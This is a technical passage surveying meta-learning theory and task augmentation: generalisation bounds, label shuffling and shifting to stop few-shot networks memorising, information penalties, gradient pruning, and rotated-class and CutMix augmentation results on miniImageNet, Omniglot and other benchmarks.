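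*A Closer Look at the Training Strategy for Modern Meta-Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2020) extended this to an $A$ learned from the same tasks. It also explains why modern methods need query sets. A 1-shot prototypical network scored on its own support photographs gets every one right whatever its embedding, because each photograph is its own prototype, so the outer loop would have nothing to learn from.

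Their proof limits the search through stability, the idea that a learner can't have overfitted much if removing any one training item hardly changes its behaviour. Suppose that leaving out one training task never changes the query loss on any task by more than $\beta$, and that the loss never exceeds $M$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R \;\le\; \hat R_{\text{query}} + 2\beta + (4n\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

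The bound is useful only if $\beta$ falls faster than $1/\sqrt n$, since otherwise $4n\beta$ grows too quickly. Chen, Wu and colleagues prove that $\beta$ is of order $1/n$ when the outer loop runs stochastic gradient descent one episode at a time and the loss meets certain conditions. With $\beta = 1/n$, $M = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the gap is at most 0.63 for 100 tasks and 0.06 for 10,000, regardless of the size of the support sets.

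An older bound, which Maurer proved in 2005, covers learners scored on the examples they adapt to. It has an additional term, dependent on $m$, for the stability of the inner loop. *Is Meta-Learning Out?* (2025), a paper on few-shot classification with limited label information, still starts from this bound. Chen, Wu and colleagues also tried an intermediate scheme, in which each support example takes a turn as the query while the learner adapts to the others. The score is nearly unbiased, because the learner adapts to $m-1$ examples instead of $m$, and for prototypical networks the scheme gives a bound of order $1/\sqrt n + 1/m$.

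The bound without $m$ holds under these conditions:

- The training tasks are independent draws from the distribution that also supplies the new tasks.
- Support and query examples are separate, independent draws from the same task.
- New tasks come with as many support examples as the training tasks had.
- The loss is bounded, and it is smooth and Lipschitz, which means that neither the loss nor its slope can change abruptly.

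The assumption that tasks are independent is doubtful for few-shot benchmarks, whose episodes share classes. The smoothness condition is doubtful too. In a published review of the paper, a NeurIPS (2020) reviewer objected that nobody had shown the required stability for ReLU networks, which the experiments use. The reviewer added that this kind of stability doesn't depend on the data, so it can't distinguish a network trained on true labels from one trained on random labels, although the two generalise very differently.

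Chen, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that although the upper bound is independent of $m$, the real gap might still depend on it. They tested this with 1,000 training tasks. On sine-wave tasks, the gap stayed roughly flat as the support set grew from 2 to 20,000 examples. On *mini*ImageNet, the gap for prototypical networks was also roughly flat between 5 and 30 images per class. But the NeurIPS reviewer thought other plots in the paper showed the gap falling with more support examples, most clearly when each task had only one query. The evidence is good enough to conclude that $m$ matters much less with query sets than without them, but not that it has no effect.

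Support examples would matter even if the gap were flat, because the bound limits only the difference between training and test loss, and more support examples can lower both. *mini*ImageNet tasks are easier with five images per class than with one, and in the bound that whole improvement appears in $\hat R_{\text{query}}$. *Improving Few-Shot Learning through Multi-task Representation Learning Theory* (2020) makes the related criticism that a bound without $m$ gives no guidance to someone who can't get more tasks, which is the position of anyone considering task augmentation.

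Query examples are also missing from the bound, though they affect how noisy each task's score is. If losses vary between tasks with variance $s_b^2$ and between the queries of one task with variance $s_w^2$, the average score over $n$ tasks with $q$ queries each has variance

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(s_b^2 + \frac{s_w^2}{q}\right).$$

With 100 tasks, $s_b = 0.2$ and $s_w = 0.5$, the standard deviation is 0.054 for one query per task and 0.024 for fifteen. Unlimited queries would reduce it only to 0.020, and going lower requires more tasks.

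The bound depends on $m$ again when training tasks and new tasks have different support sizes. If each training task has 100 labelled examples but a new task will have only five, a learner that adapts to all 100 during training produces better models than it will on new tasks. *Bridging the Gap Between Practice and PAC-Bayes Theory in Few-Shot Meta-Learning* (2021) shows that this mismatch adds a penalty to the bound. The paper's remedy is to adapt to a random subset of each training task's examples, equal in size to the support set of a new task. Every further example in the training tasks then tightens the bound.

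### Turning a whole sample into one point

A query set removes the example gap by giving each task an unbiased score, but this requires at least one example beyond the support set. In *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task*, Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2023) asked how few examples per task a meta-learner needs when the number of tasks is unlimited. Their tasks are yes-or-no classifications of inputs with $d$ features. All tasks share one linear map from the $d$ features to $k$ features, and each task has its own linear classifier on those $k$ features. For instance, each task might be to sort one person's email into urgent and not urgent, with the shared map reducing $d = 1000$ word counts to $k = 10$ scores.

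One possible goal, known as multitask learning, is to classify well on the training tasks themselves. Counting adjustable numbers gives the cost. The shared map is a table of $dk$ numbers, and each of the $n$ classifiers has about $k$ more, so there are roughly $dk + kn$ in all. Aliakbarpour and colleagues prove that the VC dimension of the combined problem is of this order when $n > k$. To reach an error within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, the training set therefore needs about $(dk + kn)/\varepsilon^2$ examples in total, or

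$$m \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{dk}{n} + k\right)$$

per task. This has the same form as Baxter's $a + b/n$. For $d = 1000$ and $k = 10$, and leaving out constants and the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$, the numbers are:

| Training tasks $n$ | Examples per task |
|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 1,001 |
| 100 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 20 |
| unlimited | 10 |

Sharing the map does not help with ten tasks or fewer. Its ten rows can store a separate 1,000-number classifier for each task, so sharing it rules out no combination of classifiers. As the number of tasks grows beyond ten, each task contributes fewer of the examples needed to learn the map, but it still needs ten examples for its own classifier.

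The other goal is to learn only the shared map and leave the classifiers for later. Aliakbarpour and colleagues prove that $k + 2$ examples per task are enough for this, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$, in the realisable case, where some map allows every task to be classified without error. The floor of about $k/\varepsilon^2$ examples therefore doesn't apply in this case, though one might expect it to, since a learner that can't find a good classifier for a task also can't measure how well a candidate map serves it.

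The proof uses a yes-or-no test on each task's whole sample, rather than an estimate of the map's quality on that task. A sample passes if, once the map has compressed the examples, some linear classifier gets all of them right. In the email example with $k = 1$, the map gives each message a single score, and each person's classifier is a cut-off on that score, with the urgent messages either above or below it. A cut-off can correctly classify any two messages with different scores, whatever their labels, but not three messages whose labels, in order of score, are urgent, not urgent, urgent. The correct map never produces that pattern, but a wrong map sometimes does. The learner picks the map for which the fewest training samples fail the test.

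This also explains why $k + 1$ examples are too few. A linear classifier on $k$ features can fit any labelling of $k + 1$ points unless the points are specially aligned. Every candidate map therefore passes the test on every task, and adding more tasks does not help identify the right one.

In this argument, each task is one datapoint. Each candidate map defines a function that takes a sample of all $k + 2$ labelled examples from a task and outputs "fits" or "does not fit". The samples are drawn independently, one per task, so the ordinary theory of classification applies, with whole samples as the inputs and $n$ as the number of datapoints.

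The price is the number of tasks, because a small sample rarely exposes a bad map. If even the best classifier on top of a map errs on a tenth of a task's examples, the proof guarantees, up to constants, a chance of about 1 in 4,600 that a sample of three exposes it when $k = 1$. For $k = 10$ and samples of twelve, the guaranteed chance is about 4 in $10^{16}$. The number of tasks that the theorem asks for is accordingly

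$$n = dk^2 \cdot O\!\left(\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k+2},$$

which grows exponentially with $k$. With $d = 1000$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and constants left out, this is about 12 million tasks for $k = 1$ and $2 \times 10^{21}$ for $k = 10$. These are upper bounds, so fewer tasks may do.

More examples per task sharply reduce the number of tasks needed. With about $k\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ examples per task, or 2,300 for $k = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a number of tasks proportional to $d$ is enough. The learner that achieves this keeps all the training data and solves the training tasks again together with each new task. A learner that has to output a map needs more tasks, but the number still grows only polynomially in $d$, $k$ and $1/\varepsilon$. With samples of this size, the learner can replace the yes-or-no test with the lowest error any classifier achieves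 on the sample, so the result is no longer limited to the realisable case.

Although the training tasks can have fewer examples, a new task still needs on the order of $k/\varepsilon^2$ to learn its own classifier once the map is known. Aliakbarpour and colleagues show that a learner can find what the training tasks share even when each has too few examples to be solved individually. They suggest this as a reason to include data from many small groups when training large models, since a few examples from each could improve results even for groups that have plenty of data.

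### What an augmented task can change

All these bounds count independent draws from the task distribution, and an augmented task is not an independent draw. Suppose someone has 100 training tasks and adds nine renumbered copies of each. Putting $n = 1000$ into the bound of Zakerinia and colleagues, with the invented divergences from before, would lower the task term from 0.29 to 0.09. This is wrong, because if the copies were exact duplicates, they would leave the training objective unchanged and so could not improve the guarantee.

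A bound should count each original task and its copies as one group. The 100 groups are independent, and the average loss of a group is a single number between 0 and 1, so the argument for the task term holds with $n = 100$. Stability gives the same count, because leaving out one original also leaves out its copies, which removes a hundredth of the training data however many copies there are. This works only for copies made from a single task. A task that mixes two originals belongs to two groups, so mixing methods need their own bounds.

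Some copies add no information. In the setting of Aliakbarpour and colleagues, swapping the two labels throughout a sample nominally gives a new task. But a linear classifier fits the swapped sample if and only if the reversed classifier fits the original, so for every candidate map, the copy and its original either both pass the test or both fail it. Renumbering the labels did not help the prototypical networks of Rajendran and colleagues for the same reason.

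When the learner does treat the copies differently, they affect other parts of the bound, most directly the training error. As in the dog-and-cat example, renumbered copies raise a memorising model's training error, so the outer loop favours models whose training error is a better guide to their true error. Copies from a symmetry can also reduce variance, but the bounds above don't reflect this because they depend on the range of the loss, not its variance. Augmentation might lower the divergences as well if it steers training away from solutions that store facts about individual tasks in the weights, but the bounds don't guarantee this.

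Transformations that widen the task distribution also add the mismatch term from Liu's bound, which more tasks or examples cannot reduce. Transforming only the support set has a similar effect. *Learning an Explicit Hyperparameter Prediction Function Conditioned on Tasks* (2021) gives a bound for support/query training with a separate term for the difference between the distributions of support and query examples. Rotating the support photographs would create such a difference unless the queries were rotated in the same way.

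Liu also analyses training on a broad range of tasks when only a narrow subset matters at test time. Widening creates this situation if the new tasks never occur in the test. The bound sums a contribution from every training task but divides by the number of training tasks in the subset. If the additional tasks are only weakly related to the subset, the sum can grow while the divisor stays the same, and the guarantee gets worse as $n$ increases.

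## Why does changing the labels make a model use its examples?

Renumbered copies do not count as new independent tasks, but they can stop a model from ignoring its support set. Rajendran and colleagues explain why in terms of conditional entropy, the uncertainty about a label that remains once the input is known:

$$H(Y|X) = -\sum_{x,\,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 p(y|x).$$

The sum runs over the pooled examples of all training tasks. If a photograph of a dog has label 3 in every task, it adds nothing to the sum. If the photograph has label 0 in half of the tasks and label 1 in the other half, the uncertainty about its label is one bit.

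If the loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right label, a model that sees only the photograph, and not the support set, has an average loss of at least the conditional entropy $H(Y|X)$. When this entropy is zero, a network can bring its training loss close to zero by memorising. When it is raised, the network can get its average loss below $H(Y|X)$ only by using the support set.

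Ordinary data augmentation leaves the conditional entropy of the label given the image unchanged, because a dog tilted by ten degrees keeps its label. Rajendran and colleagues call this CE-preserving, and they argue that meta-learning also needs CE-increasing changes. Rotations that create new classes don't prevent memorisation by themselves. A dog turned by 90 degrees may count as a new class, but if that class always has the same label number, a network can memorise that number too.

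### One key for the support set and the query set

For each task, Rajendran and colleagues' CE-increasing method draws a random key $\varepsilon$ and replaces every label $y$, in both the support and query sets, with $y' = g(\varepsilon, y)$. In classification the key is a renumbering of the classes, and in regression it is a constant added to all the labels. They compare this to encryption. The model can't tell from a photograph of a dog which number dogs have in this task, but it can learn the number from a labelled dog in the support set.

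The key has to be the same for both sets. Giving every photograph its own random label would raise the conditional entropy just as much, but the support set would then contain no information about the query labels. For a five-class training task, and a network that recognises every training class, the uncertainty about one query label in bits is:

| Labels | Given the photograph | Given the photograph and the support set |
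|---|---|---|
| fixed numbers | 0 | 0 |
| fixed numbers, tilted photographs | 0 | 0 |
| one random renumbering per task | 2.32 | 0 |
| a fresh random label for every photograph | 2.32 | 2.32 |

The difference between the two columns forces a model to use the support set. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers made this point with the example of random labels, and concluded that higher conditional entropy is not enough for generalisation.

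### How much uncertainty a key adds

Theorem 1 of the paper gives the size of the increase. Let $\varepsilon$ be independent of $X$ and $Y$, and suppose that the map $(\varepsilon, x, y) \mapsto (x, y')$ is one-to-one, so that the input and the new label together determine the key and the old label. Then

$$H(Y'|X) = H(Y|X) + H(\varepsilon).$$

The proof is short:

1. Because the map is one-to-one, each pair $(x, y')$ comes from exactly one triple $(\varepsilon, x, y)$, so the two have the same probability. Since the key is independent of the data, $p(x, y') = p(\varepsilon)\,p(x, y)$.
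2. Taking the negative logarithm and averaging gives $H(X, Y') = H(\varepsilon) + H(X, Y)$.
3. The chain rule for entropy is $H(Y|X) = H(X,Y) - H(X)$. Subtracting $H(X)$ from both sides of step 2 gives the result.

Pose prediction satisfies the condition. Each picture of an object has one correct angle, so $H(Y|X) = 0$ before augmentation. Rajendran and colleagues measure angles on a scale from 0 to 10, and for MAML they draw the key from 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. These values are apparently fractions of a full turn, because the paper treats larger sets of values as approaching uniform noise over the whole circle. A picture whose angle is 3 then gets the label 3, 5.5, 8 or 0.5 (10.5 wrapped around). Each label corresponds to only one key, so the conditional entropy rises by $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. A model that uses only the picture does best to guess the average of the four labels, 4.25, which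 gives a mean squared error of 7.8, whereas before augmentation the error could have been zero.

Shuffling five class numbers doesn't satisfy the condition, because the map is not one-to-one. If the dog's new number is 3, there are 24 possible keys, one for each way of numbering the other four classes. There are 120 ways to number all five classes, so the key has an entropy of $\log_2 120 = 6.9$ bits, but a label with five possible values can have at most $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. Rajendran and colleagues argue directly, without the theorem, that shuffling makes all the labels equally likely, which is the greatest possible uncertainty. If the labels were fixed before, shuffling adds 2.32 bits of uncertainty per query.

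The model needs the rest of the 6.9 bits only to answer queries from the other classes. The first class can have any of five numbers, which leaves four possibilities for the second class, three for the third, two for the fourth and one for the fifth. The uncertainties are 2.32, 2, 1.58, 1 and 0 bits, which add up to 6.9. A model that answers queries from all five classes must therefore get the whole numbering from the support set.

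### Shuffling compared with regrouping

Few-shot image benchmarks already shuffle their labels, so Rajendran and colleagues measured the effect by taking the shuffling away. They compared three ways of making 5-way 1-shot tasks from the 64 training classes of *mini*ImageNet:

- Fixed tasks. They divided the classes into non-overlapping groups of five, which gives about a dozen tasks, and never changed the numbering inside a group.
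- Shuffled labels. The groups stayed the same, but the numbering inside each group changed at random.
- Shuffled labels and new groups. Each task took any five classes in random order, which is the usual practice and allows about 915 million ordered choices.

They also ran the comparison on Omniglot and on D'Claw, a small dataset that they photographed themselves. It shows objects between the fingers of a robot hand, and the model has to classify whether the object is the right way round. D'Claw has only 20 classes with 35 images each, and its tasks have two classes. Accuracy on new classes was:

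| | Fixed tasks | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels and new groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| *mini*ImageNet, MAML | 30.2% | 42.7% | 46.0% |
| *mini*ImageNet, prototypical networks | 32.5% | 32.5% | 37.2% |
| *mini*ImageNet, matching networks | 33.8% | 33.8% | 39.8% |
| D'Claw, MAML | 72.5% | 79.8% | 83.1% |
| Omniglot, MAML | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.7% |

On *mini*ImageNet, shuffling the labels alone improved MAML by 12.5 points, and regrouping the classes added another 3.3. Prototypical and matching networks, whose predictions don't depend on how the classes are numbered, gained nothing from shuffling but gained 4.7 and 6.0 points from regrouping. Their poor results on fixed tasks must therefore come from learner overfitting. With a dozen fixed groups, the network only has to tell a dog from the same four other classes, and regrouping makes it learn more distinctions. So shuffling reduces memorisation,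 while regrouping mainly reduces learner overfitting.

The design lacks a fourth setting, with new groups but fixed labels. Yin and colleagues had tested something close to it. Each class kept one number from 1 to 5 throughout training, and every task combined one class for each number, which allows hundreds of thousands of groups. MAML reached only 26.3% on 5-way 1-shot *mini*ImageNet tasks. Yao and colleagues used the same design and got 32.9%. The implementations differ, so differences of a few points mean little, but both figures are close to the 30.2% that MAML reached with a dozen groups. More groups seem to help MAML little as long as each class keeps its number.

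The middle column is new, and it is needed to tell how much of the 16-point gap came from the numbering. The comparison of fixed tasks with the usual practice adds little to Yin and colleagues' finding that MAML overfits when the labels are fixed. One NeurIPS reviewer thought this was true of the classification experiments in general.

The Omniglot results are harder to interpret. They suggest that fixed labels do no harm when there are plenty of classes, but Yin and colleagues found otherwise on 20-way 1-shot tasks. With fixed labels, MAML classified 7.8% of the queries correctly, where guessing gives 5%. Yao and colleagues followed the same protocol and report 87.4% for plain MAML. This 80-point gap between nominally identical experiments means that whether MAML memorises depends heavily on implementation details, and that the gain from any remedy depends on whose baseline it is compared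 with.

### Limiting what the network can store

For problems whose labels can't be shuffled, such as pose prediction, Yin and colleagues proposed penalising the information a network stores. Memorising the reference angles of the training objects requires storing more information than reading them from the support set, so the penalty favours networks that adapt.

Yin and colleagues tried the penalty in two places. The first version passes the query picture through a noisy intermediate code, which limits how much information about the picture reaches the output. This prevented memorisation in some runs but not others, depending on the learning rate. They suspect that the network avoided the limit, possibly by working out the answer before the noisy code and passing on only the answer, which takes few bits.

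The second version limits what the weights can store. Each weight that the inner loop doesn't adapt becomes a random variable with a learned mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the outer loop minimises

$$\text{query loss} + \beta \sum_{\text{weights}} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right).$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weights' distribution and a standard normal distribution. A weight with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ adds nothing to the sum, but it is pure noise and can't store anything. A weight held close to 1, with $\sigma = 0.1$, adds 2.3. The factor $\beta$ has to be tuned. If it is too small, the network memorises, and if it is too large, the network can't store what it needs to solve any task.

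In pose prediction, the penalty on the weights lowered MAML's mean squared error on new objects from 5.39 to 2.26. Yin and colleagues also tested conditional neural processes, or CNPs, which summarise the support set in a vector and feed it to the network with the query. A plain CNP had an error of 8.48, about the same as the 8.3 from always guessing the middle of the scale if the angles are evenly spread. Ordinary weight decay reduced the CNP's error to 6.86, while the penalty reduced it to 2.89. So the limit has to fall on the part of the network that could answer without the support set, because a general limit on the weights isn't enough.

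With fixed labels, the penalty also raised MAML's accuracy from 7.8% to 83.3% on 20-way 1-shot Omniglot, and from 26.3% to 43.6% on 5-way 1-shot *mini*ImageNet. The *mini*ImageNet result is only 2.5 percentage points better than a nearest-neighbour baseline, which finds the most similar support image and scored 41.1%.

### Shifting the labels

For regression, Rajendran and colleagues shift all of a task's labels by the same random constant. Their sine-wave test divides the input range from −5 to 5 into ten short intervals with gaps between them and gives each interval its own wave. A model can memorise the waves because the input determines which one applies, and one continuous function can fit all ten. Shifting each task's labels by a random constant between −1 and 1 prevents this, because the input alone no longer determines the output. When Gogoi and colleagues repeated the test with five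 support examples, the shifts lowered MAML's mean squared error from 0.15 to 0.04.

Pose prediction was the harder test, and three groups have now run it. These are their mean squared errors on new objects:

| | Yin and colleagues | Rajendran and colleagues | Yao and colleagues, 10 support pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 5.39 | 3.74 | 3.10 |
| MAML with shifted labels | | 2.34 | 2.55 |
| MAML with the information penalty | 2.26 | | 2.91 |

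Rajendran and colleagues found that the original MAML baseline was weak because its weight decay was too strong. Removing the weight decay lowered the error from 5.39 to 3.74, and shifting the labels then lowered it to 2.34. With the weight decay in place, shifting the labels only lowered the error from 5.39 to 4.99. Errors of 3.74 and 2.34 correspond to typical mistakes of about 70 and 55 degrees, so even the better model was poor at the task. Rajendran and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the 2.26 that Yin and colleagues report for the penalty, even with their public code and advice. The penalty's advantage was much smaller in Yao and colleagues' runs too. Shifting the labels has stronger support, since it beat plain MAML in both papers that tried it.

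The key can be too large. Drawing shifts uniformly from the whole circle made MAML with the penalty worse, even though the symmetry argument suggests this should work best, since the reference orientations are arbitrary. The gap between training and test error shrank, but only because the network no longer fitted the training tasks well. Rajendran and colleagues suspect that so much noise made the gradients too erratic for their network and learning rate. They then varied the number of possible shifts, where $n$ equally likely values add $\log_2 n$ bits. Plain MAML did best with two values and MAML with the penalty did best with four. All the methods got worse beyond that.

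The NeurIPS reviewer who raised the example of random labels had asked for this kind of experiment, to see how generalisation changes as the conditional entropy goes up. One or two bits improved generalisation and more harmed it, even though every key could be recovered from the support set. The theorem gives the amount of information a model must take from the support set, but it doesn't show whether gradient descent will find a model that does so.

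Another reviewer complained that adding a constant was the only new augmentation in the paper, and wanted to see at least two. The reply did not convince this reviewer, who was nevertheless willing to see the paper accepted. The complaint still holds, because the paper suggests one more method, shuffling the output dimensions when each label is a list of numbers, but does not test it.

### Is a constant too easy to learn?

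Yao and colleagues raise a more serious objection. They accept that shifted labels make the model depend on its support set, but argue that learning the added constant "is as easy as modifying a bias", so the training tasks teach the network little else.

Suppose a network has memorised the angle of every training picture, so that its output $h(x)$ equals the original label $y$, and it has an adjustable constant $b$, initially zero, added to the output. Training now shifts all the labels by $\varepsilon$. On one support picture, the squared error is $(h(x) + b - y - \varepsilon)^2$, and its slope with respect to $b$ is initially $-2\varepsilon$. A single gradient step of size 0.5 sets $b = \varepsilon$, which makes every query answer right. The network uses the support set, so this is not complete memorisation in Yin and colleagues' sense, but the weights still store the reference angle of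 every training object.

This objection is weaker for pose prediction, because a wrong reference orientation shifts all of an object's angles by the same amount. A network that has learned to correct a constant shift has therefore learned something it needs. But a constant correction isn't quite enough if the labels wrap around the circle, as they do in Rajendran and colleagues' experiments with CNPs. If a full turn is 10 units, half a turn changes 3 to 8 and 8 to 3, so the correction is +5 for one picture and −5 for the other.

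Yao and colleagues also put the objection formally. They propose two criteria for a useful task augmentation $g$, which turns a support set $S$ and a query set $Q$ into $g(S)$ and $g(Q)$:

1. The predictions on the new task should depend more on the support set than the predictions on the original task did, as measured by mutual information.
2. The new query set should carry information about the shared parameters beyond what the original query set carries, $I(\theta;\, g(Q) \mid Q) > 0$.

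Shifted labels provably meet the first criterion, with a gain of at least $H(\varepsilon)$, but fail the second, because they add exactly zero information about $\theta$. Given the original query set, the shifted one adds only the value of $\varepsilon$, which is independent of $\theta$.

But the second criterion is too strict. The same argument applies to any random change to the query set alone, as long as the randomness is independent of the parameters. Flipping the query images horizontally therefore fails the criterion, and so does shuffling the class numbers, which improved MAML by 12.5 points on *mini*ImageNet. Such augmentations add no information about the parameters, but they alter the training objective and therefore which solutions training favours. MetaMix, Yao and colleagues' method, meets the second criterion because it mixes support examples into the query set.

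Their experiments support the objection better than the proof does. In pose prediction, shifted labels lowered the error from 3.10 to 2.55 and MetaMix lowered it to 2.44, so shifting the labels gave most of the gain, and the two methods' confidence intervals overlap. The other test was on drug activity. Each of its 4,276 tasks is an assay that measures how strongly various compounds act on one protein, and the model predicts the strength for new compounds. The squared correlation between predictions and measurements, averaged over four sets of test assays, was 0.27 for ANIL, a version of MAML that adapts only the last layer. Shifted labels raised it to 0.29 and MetaMix to 0.32.

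The shift did much less here than in pose prediction, partly because adding a constant to all of a task's predictions doesn't change their correlation with the measurements. Learning to correct a constant therefore can't raise the score directly. Proteins also differ in which compounds act on them, not just in how strongly compounds act on average. Shifted labels seem to work best when real tasks differ in the same way as the augmented ones, so the design of a new augmentation should probably start with what a model will have to find out about a new task.

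### Changing the gradients instead of the labels

Choosing a key takes some knowledge of the problem, so some researchers have tried methods that don't change the data. The simplest, from Gogoi and colleagues, adds noise to the gradients. They argue that this noise pushes the network out of the memorising solution and towards one that adapts. Their error on the sine waves was 0.02, compared with 0.04 for shifted labels. With fixed labels, they report 82.4% accuracy on 20-way 1-shot Omniglot and at most 32.6% on 5-way 1-shot *mini*ImageNet.

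These results are weak evidence that the noise does anything. The baseline MAML figures, 7.8% and 26.3%, are identical to those of Yin and colleagues, so they were probably not new runs. Yao and colleagues' plain MAML, with no remedy, reached 87.4% and 32.9% in the same settings, slightly better than the noisy version. The noise was also tiny, with a standard deviation of $7 \times 10^{-7}$ in the inner loop on the sine waves, about 14,000 times smaller than the 0.01 standard deviation of the network's initial weights. The D'Claw figures are also inconsistent. The text gives an accuracy of 73.1%, but the table gives 82.36% for all three versions of the noise, the same number as in the Omniglot table.

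Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization in Meta-Learning via Meta-Gradient Augmentation*, have a more developed method. For each task, it works as follows:

1. Adapt the full network to the support set as usual, and compute the gradient of the query loss for the outer loop.
2. Go back to the starting weights and remove a small share of them. The preferred rule removes those with the largest product of weight and query-loss gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change without that weight.
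3. Adapt the remaining network to the same support set, and compute its query gradient.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with different shares removed, then add all the gradients together to update the starting weights.

Pruning is meant to remove the weights that store memorised answers, so that the smaller network has to rely on the support set. With three smaller networks per task, training took about three times as long. On 5-way 1-shot tasks from CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, first-order MAML with ordinary image augmentation reached 68.1% accuracy. Adding the information penalty raised this to 69.5%, MetaMix to 70.4% and pruned gradients to 72.1%. On *mini*ImageNet, the same four methods reached 52.2%, 52.7%, 53.3% and 54.7%. With a smaller network, MetaMix and pruning both reached 46%.

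These gains may have little to do with memorisation. Wang and colleagues also applied pruning to prototypical networks, which can't memorise a numbering and have no inner-loop steps to repair. Accuracy on *mini*ImageNet rose from 51.7% to 58.3%, a larger gain than MAML's with the same network. Pruning may therefore work mostly as a general regulariser, much like dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

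Wang and colleagues also argue that label shuffling is only a "short-lived" solution. They tracked accuracy during the inner loop on the bird tasks. With fixed labels, the network got 28% of answers right before any adaptation, compared with 20% for guessing. With shuffled labels, it started near chance, but accuracy jumped after one gradient step and then barely changed over the next four. They conclude that the network recovers its memorised knowledge in a single step, after which there is nothing left to adapt.

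Successful adaptation would also produce the same curve. A network that already recognises the birds may need only one step to learn the numbering. The pruned networks improved more gradually, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that they rely more on adaptation, but slow adaptation is no advantage in itself. Accuracy on new classes is the better test, and training with pruned gradients beat the usual training by a few points on it, with the labels shuffled as before.

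## How can one task or class be turned into several?

Shuffling the class numbers gives a benchmark more tasks but no more classes. Liu, Chao and Lin create more by treating photographs rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees as new classes. Santoro and colleagues had already done this in 2016 on Omniglot, where it suits the data because a handwritten character turned on its side still looks like a character and may resemble a real one missing from the training set.

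### Rotated photographs as new classes

The three rotations turn 64 training classes into 256, and the number of possible groups of five rises from 7.6 million to 8.8 billion, though all of them reuse the same photographs. Liu, Chao and Lin build each training task in three steps:

1. Set the probability $p$ that a class in the task is a rotated one. It starts at zero and climbs steadily to a maximum, $p_{\max}$, over the first 80,000 tasks.
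2. For each of the five places in the task, choose a rotated class with probability $p$ and an original class otherwise.
3. Turn all the images of a rotated class, support and query alike, through the same angle.

Under this procedure, a task can contain both dogs and sideways dogs as separate classes, so the network has to learn to use orientation to tell them apart. Ordinary augmentation by rotation keeps the old label and teaches the network to ignore orientation. The paper compared the two uses of rotation with R2-D2, a method whose inner loop fits a ridge regression to the embeddings of the support images. Rotation generally raised accuracy when the rotated images got new labels, but it did not help and sometimes lowered accuracy when they kept the old ones.

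The best $p_{\max}$ was 0.5 on CIFAR-FS and 0.25 on *mini*ImageNet. At 0.25, each original class is nine times as likely to appear as each rotated one. At 0.75, where all 256 classes are equally likely, the gain disappeared. This fits the earlier calculation, in which copies that widen the task distribution reduce variance but add bias, so a moderate amount works best. Liu, Chao and Lin compared values of $p_{\max}$ on the test classes and then used the best ones in their other runs, so their gains are probably a little too high.

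They also retrained each method with the validation classes added to the training set, which makes it possible to compare rotated classes with real ones. The third benchmark in the comparison, FC100, sorts the 100 classes behind CIFAR-FS into 20 broad categories and gives training, validation and testing different categories. For prototypical networks, the accuracy on 5-way 1-shot tasks was:

| | Original classes | With rotated classes | With validation classes |
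|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 71.9% | 74.2% | 73.2% |
| *mini*ImageNet | 58.7% | 60.5% | 60.1% |
| FC100 | 37.5% | 38.9% | 43.6% |

On CIFAR-FS and *mini*ImageNet, adding 192 rotated classes raised accuracy slightly more than adding 16 real ones. On FC100, adding 20 real classes from four new categories raised accuracy by 6.1 points, while rotation raised it by only 1.4. Rotation can apparently make up for a shortage of classes similar to those already in the training set, but it's a poor substitute for classes from new categories.

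### Support, query, task and shot

Rotating whole classes changes the support set and the query set together. Ni and colleagues asked what happens when the change falls on only one of them, and distinguished four modes of augmentation:

- Support augmentation alters only the support images.
- Query augmentation alters only the query images.
- Task augmentation alters every image of a class in the same way to make a new class.
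- Shot augmentation adds altered copies of the support images, so that a 1-shot task has two or more images per class. It also works at test time.

CutMix was the most successful of the transformations tried in each mode. It pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the area. If a patch from a bus photograph covers a quarter of an owl photograph, the target becomes 75% owl and 25% bus. A model that gives exactly those probabilities has a loss of 0.56. A model that gives "owl" 0.99 and splits the rest evenly among the other four classes has a loss of 1.51, so a confident guess based on one visible feature gives a higher loss.

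The following figures are for R2-D2 with ResNet-12, a 12-layer network, on 5-way 1-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, and each has a standard error of about 0.35 points. The baseline, which already used flips, crops and colour changes, scored 71.95%.

| | Support images | Query images | Whole classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 72.79% | 75.97% | 72.72% |
| MixUp (averaging two images) | 71.86% | 72.93% | 72.05% |
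| Erasing random patches | 72.30% | 73.05% | 71.09% |
| Rotation | 71.13% | 72.02% | 73.79% |

Rotation was the best way of making new classes, with an accuracy of 73.79%, 1.8 points above the baseline. Horizontal flips, the best form of shot augmentation, reached 73.25%. CutMix on the queries beat the baseline by 4.0 points.

Ni and colleagues conclude that augmenting support images often does harm. With ResNet-12, six of the nine transformations they tried lowered 1-shot accuracy. But with a four-layer network, all nine raised it, by up to two points, so the harm is specific to the larger network. With both networks, augmenting query images worked better than augmenting support images.

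One reason is that the query images and their labels supply the targets that the outer loop learns from. In another experiment, Ni and colleagues replaced each class's support images during training with five fixed pictures of random noise. Accuracy on new classes was still 58%, nearly three times chance. They call this a small degradation, which understates a loss of more than 13 points, but the result does show that much of what the network learned did not depend on the training support images.

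This result counts against the simplest form of the analogy, in which a whole task corresponds to a datapoint. If that were right, making new tasks should be the most effective augmentation. The results fit better with describing a meta-learner as a function $F_\theta(S, x)$, where the datapoint is a query together with its support set. Under that description, changing $x$ comes closest to ordinary data augmentation.

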